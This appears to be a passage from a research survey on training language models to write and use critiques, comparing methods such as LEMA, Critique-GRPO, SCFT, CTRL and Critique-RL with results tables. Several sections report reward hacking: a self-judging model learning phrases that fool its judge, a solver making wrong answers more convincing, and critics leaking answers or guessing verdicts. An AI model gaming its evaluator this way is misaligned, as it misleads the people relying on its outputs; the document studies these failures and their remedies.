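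People preferred a refinement to the first draft 59.4% of the time when the model revised it without feedback, and 63.9% of the time when it had feedback, so about two thirds of the improvement over 50% needed no critique. Small models could barely use feedback. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion parameters.

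An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, trained models to write a critique followed by a correction. In their method, LEMA, GPT-4 receives a wrong solution, identifies the faulty step, explains the error and corrects the solution. They discarded corrections with a wrong final answer. For GSM8K, they mixed about 12,500 corrections with 32,000 ordinary solutions, so the model also trained on the task it would be tested on.

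LEMA raised LLaMA-2-70B's score from 81.4 to 83.5 on GSM8K and from 23.6 to 25.0 on MATH, compared with training on ordinary solutions alone. To check whether the extra solutions inside the corrections explained the gains, An and colleagues added those solutions to the ordinary training set without the critiques. LEMA still did better on all but the smallest of the five models.

This is some of the best evidence against hidden distillation, because the control contains the same corrected solutions. The effect is small, though. With equal numbers of training tokens, LEMA led by 1.4 points on the 70B model and 1.5 on the 13B, or about 20 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. The LEMA paper also reports the best of 20 checkpoints for each method, which makes a lead of this size less certain.

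### Reinforcement learning with critiques

More recently, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared training models to write critiques with training them to use critiques, though both methods were only baselines in their paper, *Critique-GRPO*. They fine-tuned models either on critiques or on correct refinements made with the help of critiques. The averages below cover eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

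| Student | Before | SFT on critiques | SFT on refinements | GRPO | Critique-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.2 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.8 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.3 | – | – | 28.4 | 34.4 |

SFT on critiques and SFT on refinements did equally well on the base model, Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length, SFT on refinements led by more than five points and was ahead on seven of the eight tests. But the refinements had one advantage, because Zhang and colleagues used the known answers to discard the incorrect ones.

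Both kinds of SFT fell well short of reinforcement learning. The paper's main contribution (ICML 2026) is a way to add critiques to GRPO. With ordinary GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If it answers the jacket question four times and wrongly says €68 each time, all four rewards are 0, so no answer scores above or below the group's average.

In Critique-GRPO, a failure like this triggers a second round. The model receives each wrong answer with a critique and writes a refinement. If one of the refinements reaches €66 and joins the group, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.2. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean,

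$$A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R),$$

so the refinement gets 0.8 and each failed attempt gets −0.2. Training now has something to reinforce.

The update makes the refinement more likely given the question alone. For each token $\hat y_t$ of a refinement, it increases $\rho_t A$, apart from clipping, where

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t}) + \gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

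and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability without the draft or critique. This ratio gives extra weight to unlikely tokens. With $\gamma = 0.1$, raising a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.06 adds about 0.04 to $\rho_t$, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds only 0.001. The training therefore concentrates on steps that the model would rarely have taken without the critique.

The model's success at refining its answers depended heavily on the quality of the critique. After ordinary GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. Step-by-step critiques led to a correct refinement for 55% of those questions. Telling the model only that it was wrong worked for 7%, and adding the correct final answer didn't help. The model evidently needed the explanation, although a detailed critique may also contain part of the solution.

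The final scores are less clear-cut. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes some sources of bias, is a fairer baseline than plain GRPO. It averaged 42.7 on Qwen2.5-7B and 64.5 on Qwen3-8B, and Critique-GRPO scored 4.4 and 3.8 points higher. On Qwen2.5-7B, over 80% of that lead comes from solving eleven more AMC23 and AIME problems. On the other six tests, Critique-GRPO led by an average of 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 on Qwen3-8B.

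Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, starting from GRPO without its penalty for moving away from the original model. Adding critique-guided refinements raised the score by 1.3 points. Adding extra weight on unlikely tokens raised it by another 3.1, most of it again from a few competition problems.

The Llama result is more persuasive. Critique-GRPO beat GRPO by 6.0 points overall and by 5.6 on the six larger tests. (These figures use averages recalculated from the individual scores, because the printed averages don't match them.) Llama also lacks Qwen's tendency to improve under almost any reward. Part of the lead may come from removing the penalty, which the GRPO baseline kept, but removing it added only 1.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

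### Which parts of a refinement should the model learn?

A model that writes a good answer with a critique in front of it may depend on that critique. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, deal with this by giving less weight to the tokens that depend on it most. For each token of a revised answer, they calculate

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})},$$

the token's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. They cap this weight and multiply the token's ordinary GRPO update by it. If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the critique and 0.6 without it, its weight is 0.67. If its probability without the critique is only 0.02, the weight falls to about 0.02 and the model hardly learns from it.

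This is nearly the opposite of Critique-GRPO, which puts the most weight on tokens that are unlikely without a critique. Those tokens may contain the new step the model needs, but they may also make sense only as a reply to the critique, such as a remark about an earlier mistake.

ICRL averaged 75.3 on five mathematics tests with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.3 for Critique-GRPO and 68.3 for GRPO. This doesn't settle which weighting is better, because ICRL also trains the same model to write the critiques, with a reward when they lead to a better second attempt. The testing probably differed too. The scores for the other methods are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published, and ICRL's scores of 93.1 on AMC23 and 65.1 on AIME 2024 can't come from a single run on tests of 40 and 30 questions.

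*SE-Bench* (2026) helps to show a limit of the weighting. A model wrote solutions while reading the documentation of a software library with made-up function names, then trained on those solutions with the documentation removed. It learned the names through SFT but scored zero with reinforcement learning. The experiment left out a ratio like $w_t$ because the names have almost no probability without the documentation, so ICRL would give them almost no weight. ICRL therefore suits critiques that bring out a step the model could nearly have found alone, but is a poor way to teach facts that appear only in the critique.

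Other recent methods use the model with feedback as a teacher for the same model without it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes this as "compiling away" the need for feedback, and both *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) train a model to do without feedback in similar ways. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that with several common training objectives, moving towards such a teacher can fail to improve the student, even if the teacher gets higher rewards. The paper proposes instead to raise the probability of what the teacher would write next at points the student itself has reached, which guarantees improvement under certain assumptions.

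A model can also learn both to use critiques and to write them. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest gains from using feedback as an input, and recommends that the model also learn to predict the feedback. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) goes further and trains a model only on its written reviews of its own attempts, with no direct training on better actions. Both studies concern agents, which get some of their feedback from their surroundings, so a combined method for mathematics still needs testing against CGD with the same teacher and questions.

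## Can a model learn from critiques it writes itself?

A model can improve modestly by training on its own critiques if the developer uses known answers to discard the bad ones. Having a model critique its work while it answers a question is less promising, because this usually lowered the score in the original CFT study.

### Self-critique at test time

Wang, Yue and Chen tried two ways of having their CFT model check its own answers. In the single-pass version, the model solved the problem, critiqued its solution and corrected any errors it found, all in one response. In the two-stage version, it critiqued the solution in a separate step and tried again if it judged the solution incorrect, making up to eight attempts.

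| Temperature | MATH, direct answer | MATH, single-pass | MATH, two-stage | Minerva-Math, direct answer | Minerva-Math, single-pass | Minerva-Math, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | – | – | 42.3 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 38.2 |
| 0.3 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 37.7 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| 0.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 34.6 |

Part of the drop comes from a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Wang, Yue and Chen raised it above zero so that repeated attempts would differ. On MATH, the best self-critique score was 2.3 points below the 80.2 that direct answers scored at temperature zero, but direct answers also lost 1.4 points when the temperature rose to 0.1. On Minerva-Math at temperature 0.6, self-critique scored slightly higher than direct answers.

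The critiques often approved wrong answers and rejected correct ones. One problem asks how many ways there are to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses. In one attempt, the model assumed that the colours had to match, answered 1, and then approved this answer. In another, it correctly answered 16 but then rejected the solution for assuming that the colours had to match, which the solution hadn't done. Even a good critique might not have helped much in the two-stage version, because the printed prompt for a new attempt contains only the question.

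*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that give models feedback in words, describes self-critique as circular, because a model that got a problem wrong for lack of some piece of knowledge can't supply that knowledge in a critique. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models have a weak ability to detect their own mistakes.

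Training on self-written critiques avoids part of this problem, because a developer can compare each critique with a known answer before training and keep only the good ones. When a model answers a new question, nobody knows whether its critique is right.

### Self-critique fine-tuning

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, call training a model on its own critiques self-critique fine-tuning (SCFT). They used small models that already reasoned at length because DeepSeek had trained them on the output of its much larger model R1. The model answers a mathematics problem and then critiques its answer. If the critique agrees with the known answer, it becomes a training target, whether the first answer was right or wrong. SCFT uses the same loss as CFT but has no separate teacher.

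The printed training record suggests that a critique needs more than the right verdict to pass the filter. In this record, the model has to find the area of a triangle, given that a neighbouring triangle has an area of 20. It correctly finds that the two areas are in the ratio 5 to 4, but applies the ratio upside down and gets 16. In its critique, it works through the problem again, notices the mistake and finishes with a complete solution and the correct answer, 25, in a box. The filter probably checks this boxed answer, which makes a critique less likely to pass by luck. It also means that the model trains on full solutions, as *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* points out.

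The control was self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own correct solutions. Wang, Song and colleagues used the same number of records for both methods and filtered both sets with known answers, so a stronger teacher can't explain any difference. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and the science test GPQA Diamond, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before | Self-distillation | SCFT |
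|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

SCFT did best on all three models, but it barely helped the smallest. On the 7B model, nearly three quarters of its 2.6-point lead over self-distillation comes from the two AIME exams, which have 60 problems in total.

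The 7B score is also the best of seven. Wang, Song and colleagues combined 1,000 critiques of wrong answers with between 0 and 3,000 critiques of right answers, and 500 worked best. They compared these mixes on the test problems, which biases the best score upward. The average of the seven scores, 60.7, may be a fairer estimate of what SCFT achieves. Even the worst mix, at 60.2, beat self-distillation.

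The difficulty of the training problems might explain the lead. In the best mix, two thirds of the records come from problems the model got wrong at first and then solved in its critique. Self-distillation uses problems the model solved without a critique, which were probably easier on average. Training on the corrected solutions alone, without the first answers, would test this.

In an outside comparison, the self-retrospection study adapted several methods to software repair, trained Qwen3.5-4B with each, and found no clear advantage for SCFT. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming tasks, the model solved 44.2% before training, 46.8% after SCFT, 47.0% after self-distillation without a filter, and 46.0% after CFT with a stronger teacher. These differences are too small to rank the methods, and SCFT may need different settings for programming.

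### Measuring reflection

Wang, Song and colleagues wanted to reduce superficial reflection, where a model writes "wait, let me check" and then gains nothing from checking. They measure this with the effective reflection ratio (ERR):

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_i a_i R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the number of reflection keywords, such as "wait", in response $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If a correct response contains three such words and an incorrect one contains seven, the ratio is 0.3.

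The ratio counts every "wait" in a correct response as effective, even if the model only repeated a step that was already right, so it doesn't measure whether reflection helped. It also tends to rise with accuracy. Before training, the 7B model had a ratio of 0.65 on MATH-500 and 0.14 on AIME 2025, largely because it solved far more of the MATH problems.

After SCFT, the 7B model's ratio on AIME 2024 rose from 0.26 to 0.38. Higher accuracy alone would have raised it to only about 0.30, so the model must also have used relatively fewer reflection words in its wrong answers. It may have spent less time on fruitless checking, but we can't tell from the ratio. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.40 even though accuracy rose slightly.

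In a more direct test, the 7B model reviewed another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Seven of those answers were correct. Before training, the 7B model corrected one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong. After SCFT, it corrected four and made one wrong, for a total of ten correct answers. Its reviewing improved, though 30 problems is a small sample. The same model solves about 18 of these problems when it answers them itself, so seeing a weaker model's attempt seems to hold it back.

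### Rewarding good reflection

In a second stage, Wang, Song and colleagues trained the SCFT model with GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems. GPT-4o read the model's reasoning and scored its reflection from 0 to 10. The score could be no higher than 2 if the model called a correct step wrong or approved a wrong one. Successful corrections earned at least 6, and the highest scores went to insights such as checking the answer by a different method. The full reward combined this score with the usual reward for a correct final answer.

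This raised the 7B model's average from 61.7 to 65.1. About 60% of the gain came from GPQA Diamond, where the score rose by 8.3 points, while MATH-500 hardly changed. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced much of this gain, but there is no 7B control trained that way to compare against.

Wang, Song and colleagues tested the rewards separately on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a smaller model already trained with reinforcement learning. Its AIME 2024 score levelled off at 42 to 44 with either reward alone and peaked near 49 with both. In the main results, however, the final score with both is only 44.2, so the benefit of rewarding reflection is uncertain. This stage also loses the main advantage of SCFT because it relies on another company's model to judge the reasoning.

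### Would a stronger critic help?

On AIME 2024, Wang, Song and colleagues compared the 7B model's own critiques with critiques by DeepSeek-R1.

| Training data for the 7B model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o's critiques from the original CFT study | 44.8 |
| Its own solutions | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 59.2 |
| Its own critiques | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 60.2 |

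The stronger critic, R1, made no difference to the average score. Its critiques may have added little because the 7B model had already learned to reason from R1. The critiques did make the model a slightly better reviewer, with 12 correct answers after review instead of 10.

Training on GPT-4o's critiques lowered the model's score by almost 11 points. This looks like format drift, because the critiques are short explanations and the model normally reasoned at length. One-problem CFT also had mixed results on models that already reasoned well. For such models, self-written critiques have the practical advantage of matching the model's own style.

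### What the known answers contribute

SCFT needs a correct answer for every training problem, though it doesn't need a stronger model. It therefore depends on the same outside information as RLVR. Wang, Song and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use where such answers are scarce.

Filtering for correct final answers is also imperfect. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, warns that it lets through "lucky guesses", solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. These errors can build up if a model repeatedly trains on its own output. The same could happen with critiques that misidentify the error but still reach the right answer.

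Full solutions help more than final answers. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that a model often misses an error in its own work but can locate it when shown a correct solution. They trained Qwen3-8B to write the same kind of critique without being shown the solution. Ordinary fine-tuning on critiques written with the solution didn't help, but on-policy distillation did, because the model trained on critiques it had written itself without the solution, guided by the version that had it.

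The original Qwen3-8B then revised its answers over up to 20 rounds, using critiques from the trained copy. On science questions it had previously failed, it scored 1.5% without critiques, 2.1% with its own untrained critiques and 21.0% with the trained critic. On hard mathematics problems, it scored 20.6% with an untrained critic and 27.4% with the trained one. Self-critique at test time can therefore work if the critic is trained first.

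Even critiques from an untrained critic helped during reinforcement learning. Wu and Raghunathan took a solver that had stopped improving under RLVR and trained it to revise its answers after reading its own critiques. Its score on first attempts, before any critique, rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. With the trained critic, the score reached 31.2%. The solver never saw a full solution, although its reward depended on known answers.

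A model may not need to train on the text of a critique. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded models only for correctly judging whether their own answers were right. On six mathematics tests, these models solved about as many problems as models rewarded for solving them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 38.4 when trained to judge and 38.9 when trained to solve, and the version trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. Training on solving, however, did little to improve judging and made one of the three models worse at it.

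### Self-critique without an answer key

Some methods described as self-supervised or autonomous still rely on known answers. In the "autonomous" setting of *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), the model receives the correct option before it critiques its failed attempt. *AudioRSI* (2026) uses rewards from a model's own judgements to train it to reason about sound, but keeps a separate reward for correct answers.

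The best result without an answer key comes from software repair. In the self-retrospection study, a model that trained only on explanations of its own attempts improved from 44.2% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It reached the same score when the researchers withheld the final test results from the explanations. But the model could still run its own tests during an attempt, and the researchers had used test results to select 767 training problems that it sometimes solved. A model working on a mathematics problem usually gets no such feedback. (In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent also improved from critiques of its own attempts, but it had privileged information.)

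In mathematics, self-judgement can work well for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base answer grade-school problems and then asked it, "Is the answer correct?" The higher the probability the model gave to "Yes", the higher the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching the result of training with known answers.

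With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its answers with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three other models as judges didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the known answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented it. A developer with only a few reliable answers may therefore still be able to use this method.

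*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the same failure without the initial success. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer the same kind of problems without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low, and trained it to prefer answers it judged correct. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

The share of answers a judge approves is

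$$p = a\,t + (1-a)f,$$

where $a$ is the solver's accuracy, $t$ is the share of right answers the judge approves and $f$ is the share of wrong ones. Training can raise $p$ by making the solver more accurate or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises $f$. At 20% accuracy, there are many wrong answers to make convincing. When Zhou allowed the model to reason normally, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points. The model in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment could also reason freely, which may be why it improved so much before it began to exploit the judge.

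Whether self-judgement works may also depend on the model family. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers worked only for Qwen models specialised in mathematics. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the conditions under which training without known answers works are unsettled.

Zhou found a remedy that needs no answer key, which is to make the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the solver's. The judge then approved only 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was asked to recompute the answer as part of its assessment instead, it still approved 71.9%, probably because the proposed answer influenced its calculation, as seems to have happened when GPT-4o assessed the polynomial. Having the model solve each problem again from scratch before criticising its earlier attempt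 could improve self-written critiques too.

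## Can critique writing be learned by reward, and does it make a model a better solver?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write critiques that help a solver correct its answers. A model that learns to judge answers usually becomes a slightly better solver too, but learning to solve problems doesn't reliably make it a better judge.

### The trouble with rewarding verdicts

The simplest reward scores only the critique's verdict, giving 1 if it correctly labels the answer right or wrong and 0 otherwise. A program can compute this for any problem with a known answer, so no teacher has to write example critiques.

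But there are only two verdicts, so if half of the answers are right, a critic that guesses will get the reward half the time. For example, a critic might object to the €68 answer to the jacket question by saying that the shop should have added the two percentages to get a 35% discount. This objection is nonsense, but the verdict "wrong" is correct, so the critique gets the same reward as one that explains the real mistake, and training makes both more likely.

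Guessing earns a critic even more reward when right and wrong answers are unbalanced. If a solver gets 80% of its problems wrong, a critic that rejects everything receives an average reward of 0.8. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, kept one right and one wrong answer to each question to address this. Their critic's verdicts were then correct 78.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% with randomly sampled answers.

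A correct verdict may also be of little use to the solver. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques by a larger model. On AIME 2025, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model revised its answers using the new critiques, its score only rose from 14.4 to 15.0. Many critiques reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning or offered only vague advice. Even the 80.6% may be unimpressive, because the solver got about 86% of these problems wrong. If the test used its right and wrong answers in their natural proportions, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored higher.

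### Rewarding critiques that lead to better answers

The main remedy is to give the critique to a solver, have it write several refinements, and reward the critic according to how many are correct. If 5 of 8 refinements are correct, the critique earns 5/8, or 0.625. Tang and colleagues add this to the reward for the verdict:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct verdict}] + \lambda\,\frac{k}{m},$$

where $k$ of the $m$ refinements are correct and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term counts only when the original answer was wrong and the critic said so.

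With $\lambda = 1$, a good critique of the €68 answer might get a reward of 1.625. The nonsensical critique about a 35% discount might lead to one correct refinement out of eight and get 1.125. GRPO compares critiques of the same answer, so the good critique now scores above the average and the bad one below it.

The solver might have corrected some answers on a second try without any critique. Comparing critiques of the same answer largely corrects for this, because those corrections add about the same amount to every critique's reward. The reward is still noisy. If a critique leads to a correct refinement half the time, the share of successes in eight tries has a standard error of about 0.18, so a single difference between four successes and five is little evidence that one critique is better than another.

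The reward can also fail if the critique gives away the answer. "Wrong. The customer pays €66" doesn't explain the mistake, but the solver can copy the number into all eight refinements, which earns the critic the maximum reward of 2. The critic has then learned to solve the problem and pass on the result. This may be fine for a developer who only wants more correct answers. But it doesn't help with problems the critic can't solve, and it gives a person reading the critique no reason to believe it.

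Tang and colleagues call this answer leakage. They used simple rules to remove likely cases from their fine-tuning data, but their reward does not penalize it. A developer could delete final answers from critiques before passing them to the solver, although the critiques might still contain every step except the last.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a stricter reward, on the grounds that a better final answer doesn't show that the critique caused the improvement. The critique must identify a real weakness, the solver must act on it, and that aspect of the answer must improve. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in images with text, rewards feedback only if it leads to a visible improvement.

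### How to measure a critic

*Critique-RL* measures critics by the accuracy of their verdicts and by how the solver's answers change after revision. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right. The critic correctly approves 48 of those answers and correctly rejects 30 of the other 40, so its verdict accuracy is 78%. The solver then revises its answers. If 12 wrong answers become right and 3 right answers become wrong, its accuracy after refinement is 69%. The paper counts corrected answers and newly wrong answers separately, because a critic that leads to many corrections may also lead to many new errors.

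*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, a method for training a critic for programming. The critic reads a program and suggests improvements, and a solver with fixed parameters then rewrites the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the new program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

Both models began as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues had the model write critiques while it could see the test results, then fine-tuned the critic to write those critiques without the results. The scores below are for CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. Both kinds of change are percentages of all problems, and F1 measures the quality of the verdicts.

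| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – | – | – |
| Untrained model | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 61.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 68.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 69.1 |

Fine-tuning improved the critic's verdicts but not the final score. The solver repaired more programs with the fine-tuned critic's help, but it also broke nearly two in five of those that had worked. After reinforcement learning, it broke only about one in nine. This training hardly changed the quality of the verdicts, so the improvement probably came from better advice.

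The trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them. With five rounds of criticism and revision, the solver solved 16.2% of the 165 problems, or about 27 instead of 13. Gains were smaller on easier tests. One round raised the score from 30.5 to 33.2 on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8 to 78.8 on MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks.

The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger solver, on CodeContests, where five rounds raised its score from 20.6 to 25.5. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored higher after one round with the untrained critic (35.4) than after one round with the trained critic (33.4).

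### Critique-RL's two stages

CTRL's reward depends only on the revised program. *Critique-RL* reports that rewards of this kind can make a critic too cautious or too aggressive. In trials with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, the researchers compared three rewards:

| Reward for the critic | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 if the refinement is correct | Too cautious |
| Correctness of the refinement minus correctness of the first answer | Too cautious |
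| 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one | Too aggressive |

A cautious critic protected right answers but fixed few wrong ones, while an aggressive critic fixed more wrong answers but also made more right ones wrong. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

This is partly because the solver already got about two thirds of the problems right, so a critic that approved everything would get about two thirds of the maximum under the reward for correct refinements. Subtracting the correctness of the first answer changes little, because it lowers the reward of every critique of that answer by the same amount. But under the reward for repairs, a critic that approves everything gets only about 0.13 per answer, so it gets more by objecting, even at the risk of spoiling a right answer.

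Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In stage I, the critic earns a reward only for a correct verdict. In stage II, training maximises

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{verdict}} - \beta_2 D,$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the refinement is correct, $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict is correct, and $D$ measures how far the critic has moved from its stage I version. The terms for the verdict and for $D$ are there to keep the critic from forgetting how to judge while it learns to advise.

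| Critic for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH | Accuracy after refinement | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 |
| Stage I only | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Stage II only | 47.6 | 79.7 |
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 |

The largest gain, 7.3 points, came from adding a fine-tuned critic, before any reinforcement learning. Stage I raised verdict accuracy by 12 points but accuracy after refinement by less than two. Skipping stage I lowered the final result by only one point, so rewarding both the verdict and the refinement seems to matter more than training in two stages. The reported results are each critic's best during training, which makes such small differences less certain.

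With Qwen2.5-7B, the two-stage critic raised the solver's score from 45.7 to 58.4 on MATH and from 75.7 to 87.7 on GSM8K. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, the gain was only 2.4 points, or about six questions.

Training a critic is worthwhile only if putting the same effort into the solver wouldn't help more. *Critique-RL* reports that direct reinforcement learning brought the 7B solver to 49.8 on MATH, compared with 58.4 with a critic. That control looks weak, because Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a different training set to bring the same base model to 75.4 on MATH-500, a subset of the same benchmark. The comparison in *Critique-RL* therefore doesn't show that adding a critic helps more than training the solver well.

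Another result shows how hard it is to tell whether a critique caused a better answer. On TheoremQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a solver that reasons at length, improved from 21.6 to 30.4 with a critic trained by Critique-RL. It also reached 29.8 with a critic that had only been fine-tuned, whose verdicts were correct just 24% of the time. Most of the gain may have come from having a second attempt, and testing the solver's revisions without a critique would help settle this.

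### How much does the refinement reward add?

Tang and colleagues also started with the reward for verdicts, partly because generating eight refinements for every critique takes a lot of compute. They used it for 600 training steps and then added the refinement reward for another 300. They paired each critic with the model it was made from, which revised its answer only if the critic rejected it.

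| Critic | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, OlympiadBench | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned only | 15.0 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 80.4 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 80.3 |

The full method raised the AIME 2025 scores by 6.8 and 7.2 points, about two problems each. Most of each gain came before the refinement reward was added. When Tang and colleagues continued training the Qwen2.5 critic on verdicts alone, the solver scored 19.6, so the refinement reward accounted for only 1.6 of the 6.8 points. For the R1 solver, it contributed 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on OlympiadBench.

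The verdict reward worked better than the guessing problem would suggest. Guessing on balanced data earns an average reward of 0.5, but checking the solution can earn more, so training still favours checking. The Qwen2.5 critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning. On ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in a solution, the critic had an F1 score of 68.0, compared with 49.7 for the untrained model, even though its training data never identified the wrong step. Some of that improvement may have come from the earlier fine-tuning on a larger model's critiques.

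Yang and colleagues likewise describe the verdict reward as noisy and report that sampling several times reduces the noise. Their description seems fair, since some bad critiques earn the reward, but enough good ones earn it for the critic to improve.

### Rewards without a correct answer

Most conversations and summaries have no single correct answer to check. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) therefore score a critique by whether it leads to better answers. In their method, called RCO, the solver uses each critique to write five refinements of its first answer. A judge model compares each refinement with the first answer twice, once in each order. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The critique's score is the average over the ten comparisons, so six wins, two ties and two losses would give 0.7.

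Training then shifts the critic towards high-scoring critiques. If the original critic writes critique $c$ with probability $p(c)$, the target probability is

$$p^*(c) \propto p(c)\,e^{U(c)/\beta},$$

where $U(c)$ is the critique's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a critique that scores 0.7 becomes about 2.2 times as likely relative to one that scores 0.3.

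The main control is a critic trained to write critiques that a judge model prefers, whether or not they lead to better answers. The table shows results with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as the critic, averaged over five solvers. GPT-4 judged how often the refinement was better than the first answer.

| Critic | Refinement preferred | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 42.1 | 17.1 |
| Revision without a critic | 72.6 | 54.4 | 22.9 |
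| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 58.1 | 25.4 |
| Trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| RCO | 84.3 | 71.0 | 32.3 |

RCO did best on all three measures. The scores on GSM8K and MATH are especially useful because they don't depend on a judge model's ratings. However, revision without a critic produced over 40% of RCO's gain on GSM8K. The critic was also a newer model than three of the solvers, so it may sometimes have given them the answer.

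People were poor at predicting which critiques would be useful. In dialogue, they preferred the control critic's critiques to RCO's by 42.5% to 25%, but they liked the refined answers about equally. Across all tasks, they preferred the answers refined with RCO's critiques by 47.5% to 27%. Yu and colleagues found that the control critic often wrote a fuller analysis but gave less specific advice.

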